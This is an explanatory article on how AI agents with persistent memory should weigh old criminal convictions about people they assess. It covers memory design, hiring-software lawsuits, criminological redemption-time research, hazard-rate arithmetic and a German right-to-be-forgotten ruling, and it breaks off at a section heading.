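# How AI agents with long memories should weigh old information about the people they judge

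## How AI agents remember people, and what they can do with an old fact

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks with some independence by searching databases, reading documents and calling other software. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next. It works only on the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount and is cleared when the session ends. Developers therefore add agent memory, which consists of records that the agent writes, stores outside the model and reads in later sessions. Du (2026) says in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that memory turns a text generator that starts afresh each time into an agent that adapts.

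Some agents help make decisions about people, such as whom to interview or lend money to. Such an agent can hold what it learned about a person for years, so someone must decide how much an old fact should count. The designer can let the fact count in full, reduce its weight each year, hide it from the agent, or delete it. Each choice makes the agent less accurate in some way, and the errors sometimes harm people other than the one with the record.

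Suppose a 28-year-old job applicant was convicted of a robbery committed at 18 and has no recorded offence since. Laws, studies and engineering techniques support different conclusions about what an agent should do with that record.

### From an event to a judgement

Suppose the applicant first applied to this employer two years ago, at 26, and the employer's agent received a background report. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides the handling of a memory into operations found in most systems. The record of the robbery would pass through them roughly as follows.

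The agent first turns raw material, such as a conversation or a document, into records it can keep. Some rule has to determine what it keeps, and in practice the person concerned may have little say. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under the GDPR, the European privacy law, and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without being asked. About 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. About 7% fell into the law's specially protected categories, most often health, although OpenAI states that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unprompted. These shares are approximate, because a model labelled the entries and its labels matched those of human checkers only 74% of the time on average. The study doesn't count criminal convictions, because the GDPR covers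 them separately from the specially protected categories.

The agent then summarises the information. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) describes memory as a compressed version of the past, in which the agent keeps what looks important, drops the rest and often adds its own inferences. A background report giving one conviction, its date, the sentence and the day the sentence ended might become "criminal history, not suited to handling cash".

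The offence and its date in the report are facts, but the short line "Not suited to handling cash" is a stored assessment, a judgement about a person that an agent wrote into memory earlier. Anyone who reads a dated fact can work out that ten years have passed. The agent based its assessment on the information it had when the applicant was 26, and the words will be the same when the applicant is 40. The applicant would also find the assessment hard to dispute, since there is no event to disprove.

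Such assessments are common in the ChatGPT data. Dash and colleagues found psychological content in 52% of the entries, including one that recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. They also judged 84% of entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said. This suggests that most entries were accurate when written, but an accurate note about someone's state of mind during a bad month may describe them poorly three years later.

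The agent stores the result in text files, a database or a graph of linked entries. Software may later merge duplicates, resolve conflicts between records or let old items fade. Fading has its own formulas and can fail in its own ways.

When the applicant applies again two years later, the agent selects stored records to put before the model, a step called retrieval. The software commonly searches by similarity of meaning. It turns each record and the new query into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts are about the same thing. This comparison doesn't account for a record's age unless a designer adds a time filter, so a robbery from ten years ago can match a query about criminal history as well as one from last month. The search also tends to return only the few best matches, which Hu and colleagues warn can leave out necessary information. For example, the model may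 receive the record of the robbery but not a glowing reference from a later employer.

Finally, the model makes its judgement based on everything now in its context window: the new CV, the job description and the old line about cash. An analyst using a simple credit-scoring formula can look up how much an old default lowers a borrower's score, but nobody has set an explicit weight for the line about cash in the language model. The most direct way to measure its effect is to run the same application with and without it.

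### Memory, weights and outside records

The robbery could also affect the judgement without passing through the agent's memory. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's own persistent store from knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and from outside material that software looks up on demand. If a local newspaper covered the trial and its article was in the training data, the model may link the applicant's name with the crime before the agent reads any file. The agent could also find the robbery in outside material, such as a court database or a purchased background report.

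What can be done with an old fact depends on where it is stored. Han and colleagues rate stores outside the model as the strongest for tracing where a record came from, controlling who sees it and logging its deletion, and they rate the model's weights as the weakest. A fact in the weights is hard to locate, and removing it may take retraining or machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Hu and colleagues observed in 2025 that memory held in weights was still largely confined to research, while most deployed systems relied on text histories and external databases. Facts stored that way are easier to delete, but deleting them doesn't remove records held by others. An employer that deletes the robbery from its agent's memory can learn of it again by buying a new background report.

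DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes that users should be able to read, add and delete an agent's memories and detach them from the rest of the system, and that the agent should not be able to edit them. DeChant is mainly concerned with keeping agents under control, and in hiring the users would be the employer's staff. Still, an applicant could hardly contest a record that nobody can read or delete. The ban on editing is harder to reconcile with current designs, in which the agent itself compresses and merges its memories.

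### The people whom such systems judge in 2026

Hiring has the fullest public record. Fortune (2025) reported that LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant takes a recruiter's notes and job description, identifies the qualifications the role needs and flags candidates who have them. The assistant uses a shared memory layer called the Cognitive Memory Agent. According to InfoQ's *Designing Memory for AI Agents* (2026), this layer keeps a history of past exchanges, structured facts drawn from them and learned ways of working, and it summarises material to limit storage. Engineers in the article discuss outdated information as one of the difficulties, and LinkedIn has people validate the output.

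ZenML's examples of this memory are about recruiters rather than candidates, such as one recruiter who filters by seniority before looking at skills. The assistant gets its information about candidates mainly from their profiles, which it consults as outside records. A stored habit could still lead the agent to repeat an old judgement. If the agent had stored "this recruiter passes over people with convictions", the 28-year-old could lose the job even though the agent had kept no notes about them.

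In January 2026, two job-seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company, in California over data on the applicants themselves. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that the software scores each candidate from 0 to 5 for a given job, and that the company keeps applicants' data and can use it when they later apply for other positions. It also quotes a privacy policy under which the company may draw inferences about a person's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes, which would be stored assessments. Eightfold denies the allegations and, in a statement quoted in National Law Review, says it uses data that candidates chose to share or that customers provided. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company asked the court in April 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that consumer-reporting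 law does not cover software that employers use internally.

A long memory can also work in a person's favour. Eightfold AI says on its website that a candidate who came a close second may be a valuable contact months or years later, provided the data remain available. That candidate would lose a second chance under a rule that deleted everything after a year.

How far an old record spreads depends on who controls the system that stores it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that the screening tools of Workday, a maker of personnel software, discriminate by age, race, sex and disability. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, reports that as of November 2026 the court had not decided whether they do. But it had refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers and are kept in separate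 accounts that Workday is not free to open. A note about the robbery in one employer's account would not reach the applicant's next employer, though a profile that a vendor keeps for its own purposes could.

Convictions usually reach an agent through a background check. More than 95% of US employers run these checks before hiring, according to the consumer lawyer Daniel Cohen in Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026), and a growing share process the results automatically. US law treats such a report as a consumer report, which a third-party agency compiles and someone uses to decide on credit, insurance, employment or a similar matter. Employment includes promotion and retention, so the definition also covers reports on existing employees. Lenders and landlords also buy reports on borrowers and tenants. Public accounts of agents with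 long memories are much scarcer in those two fields than in hiring, so claims about them deserve more caution.

### False, stale or unfair

People object to using an old fact because it may be false, true but no longer informative, or true and informative but still unfair to use.

Cohen's list of common errors in automated screening shows how easily different kinds of problems can be confused. One error is the mixed file, which is false because it attaches someone else's record to the applicant. Another is incomplete context, which can mislead as badly as a falsehood, for example when a report gives an arrest and omits the acquittal. The list also includes "stale information that should not appear," which is ambiguous because the information might no longer predict anything, or the law might bar it regardless of what it predicts.

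Engineers and lawmakers have their most settled answers for old information that is false. US law requires reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to assure the greatest possible accuracy, and to investigate when a person disputes an item. In AI research, Hu and colleagues test whether agents can revise or remove stored information when new evidence contradicts it, which they call selective forgetting. They give an agent long sequences in which a rewritten version of a fact contradicts the original, then check whether the agent's answers follow the later version. An agent could score perfectly on that test and still keep the applicant's robbery conviction for ever, because the conviction is true and no later evidence contradicts it.

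How stale a criminal record is depends on what the employer wants to know. An old record is still just as reliable for checking whether someone has ever had a conviction. But it may be a much weaker guide to whether a person will steal from the till at 28 than it was at 19, and data on reoffending can show how much weaker.

No such data can settle whether it is unfair to hold the old crime against the applicant. Even if everyone agreed that the robbery still raised the applicant's risk slightly, one person could think that an employer is entitled to all accurate information, and another that someone who has served a sentence and stayed out of trouble for a decade should no longer be punished.

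### What an agent can do with the robbery

| Treatment | Meaning | The applicant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | The old fact counts as much as a new one | The robbery counts as if it had happened last month |
| Discounting | The fact stays in view but counts for less as time passes | The robbery counts for less at 28 than it did at 19 |
| Sealing | An official record closes to most users, while some authorities can still see it | The court file exists, but the employer's agent cannot fetch it |
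| Expiry | A rule stops retrieval of a record, or deletes it, after a set time | Under a seven-year limit, the agent loses the conviction when the applicant is 25 |
| Erasure | Someone deletes a record and every copy or summary made from it | The conviction and the line about cash both go |
| Forgiveness | Someone ceases to hold a known wrong against a person, without having to forget it | The employer knows about the robbery and no longer holds it against the applicant |

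Giving an old fact full weight resolves none of the complaints. It is appropriate when the fact is true, still informative and fair to use, as some old facts are. For example, someone who earned a nursing degree ten years ago still has that degree.

A false record should be corrected or erased. If it attributes someone else's robbery to an applicant, giving it half weight would still wrong the applicant. Erasure has to cover the summaries as well as the original, and deletion in real systems is often incomplete. Erasing a true record is drastic, because it also destroys the evidence anyone would need later to check why the agent turned the applicant down.

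Sealing and expiry address the complaint of unfairness because they remove the fact from the decision, however predictive it is. They handle staleness only crudely, since under a seven-year limit the robbery can count in full on the last day of the seventh year and not at all the next day. If the fact was still informative, removing it also makes the decision less accurate. An employer who can no longer see records may start guessing from group averages, which harms people who never had a record.

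Forgiveness is another way to answer the same complaint. It requires that the wrong happened and that the person forgiving knows about it, so it does not apply to a mixed file, where there is nothing to forgive. Forgiving someone is also separate from predicting what they will do. A manager can forgive the robbery and still hesitate to give the robber the keys to the safe. Whether software can forgive anyone, or only the people who run it can, is a philosophical question.

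Discounting addresses staleness by letting the robbery count for as much as the evidence supports. In principle this loses no accuracy, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks it unfair to use the conviction at all. The agent also has to start from the conviction and its date, because the line about cash already reflects a judgement of the robbery as things stood when the applicant was 26. To weigh the conviction again, the agent needs an estimate of how much less likely a new offence is after ten years without one than after a single year.

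## How fast an old offence loses its predictive value

Criminologists measure this decline with the hazard rate, the chance that someone who has not reoffended so far will do so in the next period. Suppose police arrest 1,000 people for the first time, and 200 of them are arrested again within a year. The hazard rate for that year is 20%. If 80 of the remaining 800 are arrested again the following year, the hazard rate falls to 10%. An ordinary reoffending rate counts both years' arrests against the original 1,000, which gives 28%, and it can never fall. The 28% was each person's two-year risk at the time of the first arrest, so it is no use to an employer who meets one of the 720 people still without a second arrest two years later.

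### First arrests in New York

Most people who reoffend do so within a few years, so most studies of reoffending stop early and provide little information about people ten years after an offence. To fill this gap, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, used New York State records to follow more than 88,000 people for 27 years after their first adult arrest, in 1980. They concentrated on people arrested at 16, 18 or 20 for robbery, burglary or aggravated assault. These crimes are common and fairly serious, but a first arrest for one of them seldom led to a long prison term. They counted any later arrest as a new offence if it came at least 30 days after the first and was not for drunk driving.

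They then looked for the point at which the falling hazard met the risk of other people of the same age. They estimated the general population's risk by dividing the number of arrests in New York at each age by the number of residents of that age. They compared people who were 18 in 1980 with 19-year-olds in 1981, 20-year-olds in 1982 and so on, so that the sharp rise in violent crime in the late 1980s would affect both sides of the comparison.

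The two lines crossed after the following number of years without a new arrest:

| First arrest | At age 16 | At age 18 | At age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Someone with an arrest record can eventually become a better risk than the average person because the average includes people with several arrests, some as recent as last month, whereas everyone still in the study group at 7.7 years has gone that long without a new arrest.

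At the crossing point for robbery at 18, the chance of an arrest within the year was 9.6%, so someone "no riskier than other people of that age" still had a risk of roughly one in ten. The population figure also counts arrests rather than people, so a New Yorker with three arrests in a year adds three to the total. This makes the typical resident look riskier than they were, so the crossing point comes earlier.

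Comparison with people who have never been arrested sets a harder standard. State files contain no record of these people, so Blumstein and Nakamura estimated their number by subtracting first-time arrestees from the population at each age. Their hazard of arrest was below 3% even at 16, when it was highest. The hazard for people with a record came close to that of the never-arrested but remained higher even after 20 years, so an employer has to decide how small a difference to accept.

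With a tolerance of five percentage points, people first arrested at 18 for a violent offence qualified after 8.0 years, and those arrested for a property offence after 4.8. These figures are cautious because they use the top of the 95% confidence interval around the hazard. The best estimates give 7.0 and 4.2 years. Few people remain in the sample after many years without an arrest, and if they qualified as soon as their risk was statistically indistinguishable from that of people with no record, a smaller sample would make them qualify sooner. Five points is still a generous tolerance because the risk for people with no record is below three percent, so someone who only just qualifies could be more than twice as likely as they are to be arrested in the coming year.

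The applicant in the running example is ten years past a robbery at 18 and has passed both marks. The applicant passed the general-population mark at the age of about 25 years and 8 months, shortly before the employer's agent stored its line about not handling cash. But the New York figures start from an arrest, and the applicant was convicted. Blumstein and Nakamura expected the times to be longer for convicted people, because some of the people arrested had done nothing.

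### Other years, other states and longer records

The earlier study covered only people first arrested in New York in 1980, so its results were directly useful to few employers. In a follow-up, *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2012) added people first arrested in New York in 1985 and 1990, and in Florida and Illinois in 1980. This time they concentrated on people whose arrest had led to a conviction, and they replaced the moving comparison with two fixed levels of risk, a 10% and a 3% yearly chance of arrest. The lower level is close to the risk of people with no record.

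For a violent first offence, the hazard took 4 to 7 years to fall below 10%, depending on the sample, and 11 to 15 years to fall below 3%. For a property offence, it took 3 to 4 years to fall below 10% and 8 to 11 years to fall below 3%. These ranges again use the cautious end of the confidence interval.

At ten years, the applicant would be below the 10% line in every sample but not yet securely below the 3% line in any. This is more useful than a single date of redemption, but the estimates are for people aged 19 or 20 at arrest, and the violent category ranges from simple assault to rape. The applicant may also have fewer than ten clean years, because only time in the community counts. If the sentence included two years in prison, the applicant has eight.

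The hazard curves from different years and places started apart and drew closer. In the first two years after arrest, the 1985 group in New York had a hazard about 21% higher than the 1980 group. By years six to eight the gap was about 3%. Florida began 26% above New York and was level with it by the same stage. But the convergence was uneven. Illinois was a third below New York in years six to eight before catching up, and Florida fell a quarter below New York in years eight to ten. An agent could reasonably use the shape of the curve, but it would be a mistake to apply precise New York figures in Chicago.

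An employer hiring a cashier may worry less about an arrest for disorderly conduct than about one for theft or violence. Blumstein and Nakamura found that the type of a first offence was associated with the type of the next, especially for violence, and that the association weakened over time. *Resetting the Record* (2024), a guide from the US research organisation RAND, reports that most people who offend don't specialise, and that the type of a past conviction doesn't reliably predict the type of a future one. It lists the time since the last conviction, the person's age and the number of earlier convictions as by far the best predictors. The two sources differ most on recent violence. After ten years, both give an employer little reason to treat a robbery as a sign of trouble at the till in particular.

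An old offence loses its predictive value much more slowly when the person has many convictions. Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland (2011), in *Predictive Value of Criminal Background Checks*, followed people convicted in the Netherlands over a long period and compared them with people who had no conviction. Young people with a single conviction came to resemble the comparison group after about ten clean years, and people who were older at their last conviction did so considerably sooner. People with extensive records took more than 20 years or never did. The applicant, who has one conviction from age 18, is in the first group and has just reached ten years. If the applicant had five convictions between 18 and 22, ten clean years would count for much less.

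### Why the risk falls even if nobody changes

A group's hazard of reoffending would fall over time even if nobody in it changed. Some people do grow up, find work and settle down, but a falling hazard doesn't by itself show that they have.

Suppose the people with a first conviction come in several types. Type i makes up a share p_i of the group and has a constant yearly hazard λ_i. The fraction of that type still clean after t years is exp(−λ_i t), so its members make up p_i·exp(−λ_i t) of the original group. The average hazard among everyone still clean is then

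h(t) = Σ p_i λ_i exp(−λ_i t) / Σ p_i exp(−λ_i t).

Take 1,000 people, half with a hazard of 0.30 and half with a hazard of 0.02. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism.

| Clean years | High-risk people still clean | Low-risk people still clean | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 112 | 452 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 25 | 409 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 1 | 335 | 0.021 |

The group's average risk falls by more than three quarters in ten years, although no individual's risk has changed, because most of the high-risk people have reoffended and left the group. Someone who has not reoffended after ten years had a 50% chance of being high-risk at the start and now has a chance of about 6%.

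Differentiating the formula shows that the slope of h(t) is minus the variance of the hazards among the people still clean. When the group is very mixed, the variance is large and h(t) falls quickly, which is why the curves are steep in the first years. Once nearly everyone left is of one type, the variance is close to zero and the curve goes flat.

The same arithmetic explains why the risk for people with a record approaches the risk for people without one but never quite reaches it. Suppose 10% of 18-year-olds without a record are high-risk, against 50% of those with one. Each clean year cuts the odds of being high-risk by the same proportion in both groups, so the odds stay nine times as high for people with a record. But the gap in actual risk shrinks from 11 percentage points at the start (0.16 against 0.048) to 1.4 points after ten years (0.036 against 0.022). The old conviction still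 carries information at that stage, but the risk is low in both groups.

Blumstein and Nakamura suggest that the people most inclined to offend drop out of the crime-free group early, and that a long period without crime strengthens the others' commitment to stay clean. An employer doesn't need to know which process produced the low figure to predict what the applicant will do next year. The distinction does matter for judging the applicant's past, because a low risk at 28 doesn't show that they were ever dangerous. They may have been low-risk all along, and the robbery at 18 may have been a poor guide to them even then.

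The table also shows that an employer who turned away everyone with a conviction followed by ten clean years would reject 409 low-risk people to avoid 25 high-risk ones.

### What an agent has to remember

At a criminology conference in the early 1970s, one speaker opposed putting criminal records on computers because computers did not understand redemption. Another replied that paper records didn't understand it either, and that computers could at least be taught. Blumstein and Nakamura recount the exchange in the National Institute of Justice's *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), which presented their work to a wider audience.

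On the evidence so far, an agent that gives the right weight to a conviction and the clean years since then doesn't need to forget anything to be accurate, because extra information can't make predictions worse on average if the agent uses it correctly. A case for making it forget has to rest on fairness, or on doubt that it will use the information correctly.

A stored assessment gives good reason for that doubt. In the two-type example, an agent that assessed the applicant at 19, after one clean year, would have put the risk at 14%. If it reused that figure at 28, when the correct figure is 3.6%, it would overstate the risk almost fourfold. An assessment written at 26 would be closer, at 4.7%. The old judgements that overstate risk the most are therefore those made soon after the offence, which is also when an employer or landlord is most likely to have looked at it closely and written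 something harsh.

An agent that retrieves both the conviction and its own earlier line about cash may also count the robbery twice. The line came from the conviction, so it is not a second piece of evidence, but a language model may well treat it as one.

An agent can calculate the time since a conviction from its date, but it needs a new check to establish that the applicant has stayed clean since. If the agent's memory holds no offence after the robbery, the applicant may have committed none, or nobody may have looked. An agent that discounts an old conviction only for its age would give the same discount to someone who was convicted again last spring as to someone with no later offence.

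The new check may also miss records. In *Statement of Shawn D. Bushway*, Bushway told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, that private searches by name and date of birth may miss up to half of the people who have a record. The evidence on reoffending comes mostly from official files matched by fingerprint. An agent that takes its hazard rates from those files and its facts from a private name search will conclude that some people have no record when they do.

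### Moving the estimate to the day of the check

Courts and prisons have long used formal risk scores designed for their own decisions. A parole board, for example, wants to know how likely someone is to reoffend after release, so it counts time from release. In *Providing Another Chance*, a RAND report, Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022) argue that background checks have borrowed this starting point without good reason, and that they make people look riskier than they are. They propose the reset principle, under which a model must estimate a person's risk as of the day of the check, not the day of the last conviction.

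This means using a conditional probability. Let S(t) be the share of people still clean t years after conviction. The chance of staying clean for three more years after ten clean ones is S(13)/S(10), which is 91% in the two-type example. On the day of the conviction, the chance of staying clean for three years was 67%. A score from that day would put the applicant's three-year risk at 33%, but after ten clean years it is 9%.

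To show that such a model could work, the team built one using North Carolina conviction data on more than a million people. They estimated how long people with different histories went without a new conviction, first with simple survival curves and then with machine learning, which could use more of each person's record. *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (2022), the team's summary of the work, sets conditions for similar models. They should cover people who have a record and are not in prison, and they should use convictions rather than arrests, with at least ten years of data. Their estimates should be calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the people given a 5% risk do get a new conviction, and developers should test this on people whose data they didn't use to build the model. The North Carolina model fitted its data well and was well calibrated.

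Reoffending statistics are often misunderstood because they cover different populations. In US government statistics, most people released from prison in a given year are later convicted again. In North Carolina, most people with a conviction never got a second. Both can be true because a one-year sample of releases overrepresents people who keep returning to prison. Someone who goes to prison five times in 20 years has five chances of appearing in the sample, while someone who goes once has one. The sample also leaves out the many people with a conviction who never go to prison. A model trained on prison releases would therefore overestimate how likely the applicant is to reoffend.

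The North Carolina data also showed that people with the highest initial risk, such as those with long records, eventually reached a risk level similar to that of people who had started with the lowest. This is compatible with the Dutch finding that people with extensive records take more than 20 years to catch up or never do, because the comparison groups are different. The Dutch study compared them with people who had no conviction, while RAND compared them with others who had one and were therefore easier to catch up with.

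RAND's *Having Trouble Finding Good Workers?* (2026), a brief for employers, gives more recent figures. In one group of five states, 80% of people with a criminal record did not reoffend within ten years, and in two states with higher reoffending rates, 66% did not. For someone with a first misdemeanour conviction at 22, the chance of a new conviction within the year was 3% after one clean year, 2% after five and 1.6% after eight, although it went back up to 3% in the third year.

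These percentages are far below the New York ones, and an agent could do real harm by mixing the two sets. A 3% yearly chance of conviction after a minor offence and a 10% yearly chance of arrest after a robbery measure different events in different people, decades apart. If an employer took a 3% limit from one source and the applicant's risk from the other, the comparison would be meaningless. The brief is also advocacy, as its title shows, and its most encouraging numbers are for a misdemeanour, with no equivalent series for robbery.

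### "Safe to Hire"

In *Safe to Hire*, Chase, Bushway and colleagues (2026) try to move from a demonstration to something employers might use. They used records from seven US states covering 1992 to 2021 to build a model that predicts reoffending among job candidates from their criminal records. They did this because employers now judge such records inconsistently and without explanation, with worse effects on Black and Hispanic applicants.

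The model is a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool from medical statistics. It starts from a baseline hazard h₀(t), which changes with time, and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic x of the person:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(βx).

If one extra conviction has a factor of 1.5, a person with that conviction has one and a half times the hazard of an otherwise identical person without it. This makes the model much easier to explain to a rejected applicant than most machine learning. But the plain form of the model assumes that the factor never changes, so someone with 1.5 times the risk in the first year still has 1.5 times the risk in the fifteenth. Blumstein and Nakamura tested this assumption in their New York data and found that the effects of both age and type of offence changed over time. A Cox model for background checks has to allow for that, for example by letting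 the factors shrink as clean years accumulate.

Chase and colleagues tested the model's predictions, its fairness and how well it carried over to other settings. It outperformed some existing approaches, but they concluded that problems remained with fairness and with using it in practice. The results support replacing an arbitrary rule with an estimate, but not letting that estimate alone decide who gets a job.

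The fairness problem will probably last. Bushway pointed out in the statement to the commission that leaving race out of a model does not remove its influence, because criminal histories are correlated with race, age and sex. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, a model that correctly predicts more convictions for that group is well calibrated but still reproduces the unfairness. Bushway also called the overall quality of prediction "modest at best" and noted that rare, high-risk offenders are especially hard to identify.

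In 2022 the RAND team answered that anyone judging such a tool should compare it with what employers already do. An imperfect model might still open more jobs to people whom the present system treats unfairly. That comparison is fair when the alternative is a human recruiter with a blanket ban, but it is a weaker defence of an imperfect model once an employer has an agent that could apply something better.

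### What the records leave out

Every figure so far depends on police and court records, and arrests depend partly on what the police choose to pursue. In the New York data, this shows most clearly among people first arrested for drugs in 1985, at 19 or 20. Their hazard fell for ten years and then climbed steeply. Sorting would not produce that rise. Blumstein and Nakamura thought it might be chance, but they also noted that drug arrests were rising at the time, mostly for marijuana. If that explains the rise, people with a decade of clean time came to look riskier because police priorities had changed.

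This matters most for race. The National Institute of Justice's *Potential for Redemption in Employment* (2011) reports that Black Americans were more than four times as likely as white Americans to have an arrest. Among people who had been arrested, the risk of another arrest was about twice as high for Black people shortly after the first, but the two groups became similar after a long time without a new arrest. An employer who rejects everyone with a record therefore excludes Black people at more than four times the rate of white people, although the difference in risk is only about twofold at first and later mostly disappears. Even the twofold difference may overstate any difference in behaviour, because it is also based on arrests.

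Undetected crime makes the hazard rate too low as an estimate of offending. An applicant with ten clean years may have offended without being caught. This limits what an employer can learn, but it is hard to hold against the applicant in particular, because candidates who have never been arrested may also have undetected offences. It would justify extra suspicion only if people with an old conviction were better than others at escaping notice, and it is just as plausible that police watch them more closely.

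New York's files also miss arrests in other states, so someone who moved to New Jersey and was arrested there counts as clean. Blumstein and Nakamura cite two studies of released prisoners in which roughly 8% and 10% had an arrest in another state. The true hazard is therefore higher than the measured one. A slightly higher hazard adds only a little to the wait until risk falls to the general population's level, because the curve is still falling steeply there. It could add years to the wait until risk comes close to that of people never arrested, where the curve is almost flat, so estimates of this longer wait are less reliable.

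Sealed records had the opposite effect. New York's files left out people whose every arrest had been sealed. These people had probably offended less, so leaving them out made the group look somewhat riskier than it was. Prison time made little difference, since only about 10% of those arrested for robbery went to prison and excluding them changed nothing important.

None of these errors reverses the decline, and some partly cancel out, but they make it unwise to build a fixed number of years into an agent as if it were exact.

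### Compared with whom?

A more basic objection is that these studies make the wrong comparison. *Redeemed Compared to Whom?* (DeWitt, Bushway and colleagues, 2017) disputes the practice of comparing people who have a record with others of the same age. Bushway had helped to develop that practice, so the paper partly reflects a change of mind.

Suppose two people have one conviction each, one at age 20 and the other at 30, and both have gone ten years without an arrest. The usual method compares the first with 30-year-olds and the second with 40-year-olds. Since the risk of arrest falls with age, the older person has to meet a stricter standard, and an employer has no obvious reason to want that. The method also leaves out the other people the employer hires. A firm that hires 25-year-olds with no record already accepts their level of risk, which is higher than that of 30-year-olds with no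 record. If it makes the person with the old conviction wait until their risk matches that of the 30-year-olds, it is turning away someone who may be a lower risk than its own new staff.

DeWitt and colleagues examined 139,697 people who had received entry-level jobs in long-term health care, subject to a background check. The standards implied by earlier research were so strict that many employees without a record would have failed them. The risks of people with and without records also overlapped more than those studies had implied. The researchers recommend that employers apply one risk threshold to everybody and set it where a clear majority of people without a record would pass. Such thresholds also cleared a sizeable minority of people with a record, without adding to the risk employers already accepted.

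According to RAND's 2026 brief, a 30-year-old who has gone eight years since a first misdemeanour has a 1.6% chance of a conviction in the coming year, compared with 2% for a 20-year-old with no record. An employer who would hire the 20-year-old can't justify rejecting the 30-year-old on grounds of risk alone.

DeWitt and colleagues also consider the emphasis on time since the last offence misplaced. They are criticising rules that consider only time, such as a ban on anyone with a conviction in the past ten years. Time clean remains among the strongest predictors available, and their results give an agent no reason to ignore it. The results suggest that an agent should use it as one input to an estimate of risk, alongside age and the number of convictions, and base the decision on that estimate rather than on a fixed waiting period, whether seven years or ten.

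Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because a hazard curve can't determine that. RAND's researchers leave the decision to employers and policymakers, but want regulators to give guidance because bias can easily enter into the choice. A 3% yearly chance of any arrest may be acceptable for a warehouse job but too high for a job in a children's home.

The choice between a threshold and a ranking may matter even more for an AI agent. Suppose the applicant is competing with another 28-year-old who is equally qualified but has never been convicted. In the two-type example, the applicant's risk is 3.6% and the other candidate's is 2.2%. Both pass a 5% threshold, so the employer chooses between them on other grounds. An agent told to rank the safest candidate first would prefer the other candidate every time, and so would an agent with the same instruction at the next employer.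 This 1.4-percentage-point difference could then keep the applicant out of work indefinitely, even though each agent had weighed the robbery correctly.

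## A murder conviction in a news archive, and the moral case for forgetting

An agent can estimate someone's risk correctly and still have no good reason to use the old fact behind the estimate. In *Right to be forgotten I* (2019), a case before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, both sides agreed that the old fact at issue was true. A man shot two people dead on a yacht in 1981. A court convicted him of murder the next year and sentenced him to life in prison. Der Spiegel ran three articles that named him, and in 1999 its online company put them in a free public archive. He left prison in 2002. Anyone who searched for his name online found the articles among the top results.

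In 2009, after learning that the articles were online, he asked the publisher to take them down and then sued to stop it from linking his surname with the crime. He accepted that the trial was an event of contemporary history but argued that, after some 30 years, the public no longer needed his name. He wanted to get to know people without the murders coming between them. Germany's highest civil court rejected his claim in 2012. The Constitutional Court unanimously reversed that judgment in 2019 and sent the case back, but it did not order the publisher to delete anything.

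### How the court weighed the passage of time

Earlier German cases concerned whether journalists could return to an old crime in new coverage. This case involved only archived articles, which had been lawful when they first appeared. The Federal Constitutional Court held that lawful first publication was not enough, and that a publisher must be able to justify making an article available for as long as people can reach it. An article can become impermissible with time, and permissible again if circumstances change.

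The judges reasoned that the public first wants to know who committed a crime, and later becomes more interested in its causes and consequences. Meanwhile, an offender who has returned to society has a growing interest in being left alone. The judges declined to say how many years this shift takes, and they ruled out borrowing fixed deletion periods from other fields.

The constitutional judges looked at how the articles affected this man. He had done nothing since his release to revive interest in the case, unlike two other offenders who had lost at the European Court of Human Rights after campaigning in the press. The civil court had assumed that only someone making a targeted search would find the articles, but the constitutional judges thought it highly likely that neighbours and new acquaintances would look up his name out of curiosity, and that fear of this could make him withdraw from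 people. The articles were also practically the only top results for his name, whereas on a review site newer entries put an old one in perspective. An agent that retrieves an applicant's robbery but not the ten years of work since then puts the applicant in much the same position as this man.

The court limited the man's claim. It said that nobody may filter public information to suit their preferred image of themselves, and that forcing publishers to permanently delete or alter lawful articles would generally violate press freedom. Publishers also don't have to keep checking their archives. The person affected has to complain and show a specific need for protection.

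The court pointed to a compromise between deleting the articles and leaving them fully searchable. A publisher can keep an archive page away from crawlers, the programs that index the web for search engines. It can also give the crawler a copy without the name and send readers who search for the event to the original. A historian searching for murders on a yacht would then find the whole article, including the name, but a neighbour searching for the man would generally not find it. The court left it to the ordinary courts to decide how well such methods work and how much effort publishers should make.

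The equivalent in an agent's memory would be a limit on retrieval. Someone auditing past decisions could still find the robbery, but it would not come up when a recruiter enters the applicant's name.

Another part of the judgment may matter more to employers. The court distinguished protection against damaging publications from "informational self-determination", which is roughly a person's say in how others use their data. It applied only the first, because the articles were open to everyone, including the man himself. It described the second as protection against opaque processing that attributes traits or profiles to people, and said this could bind a dominant company almost as strictly as it binds the state. A stored assessment such as "not suited to handling cash" looks much more like such a profile than like a magazine article. So an employer couldn't assume that German courts would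 treat its agent's notes as leniently as a press archive.

### Google Spain and Article 17

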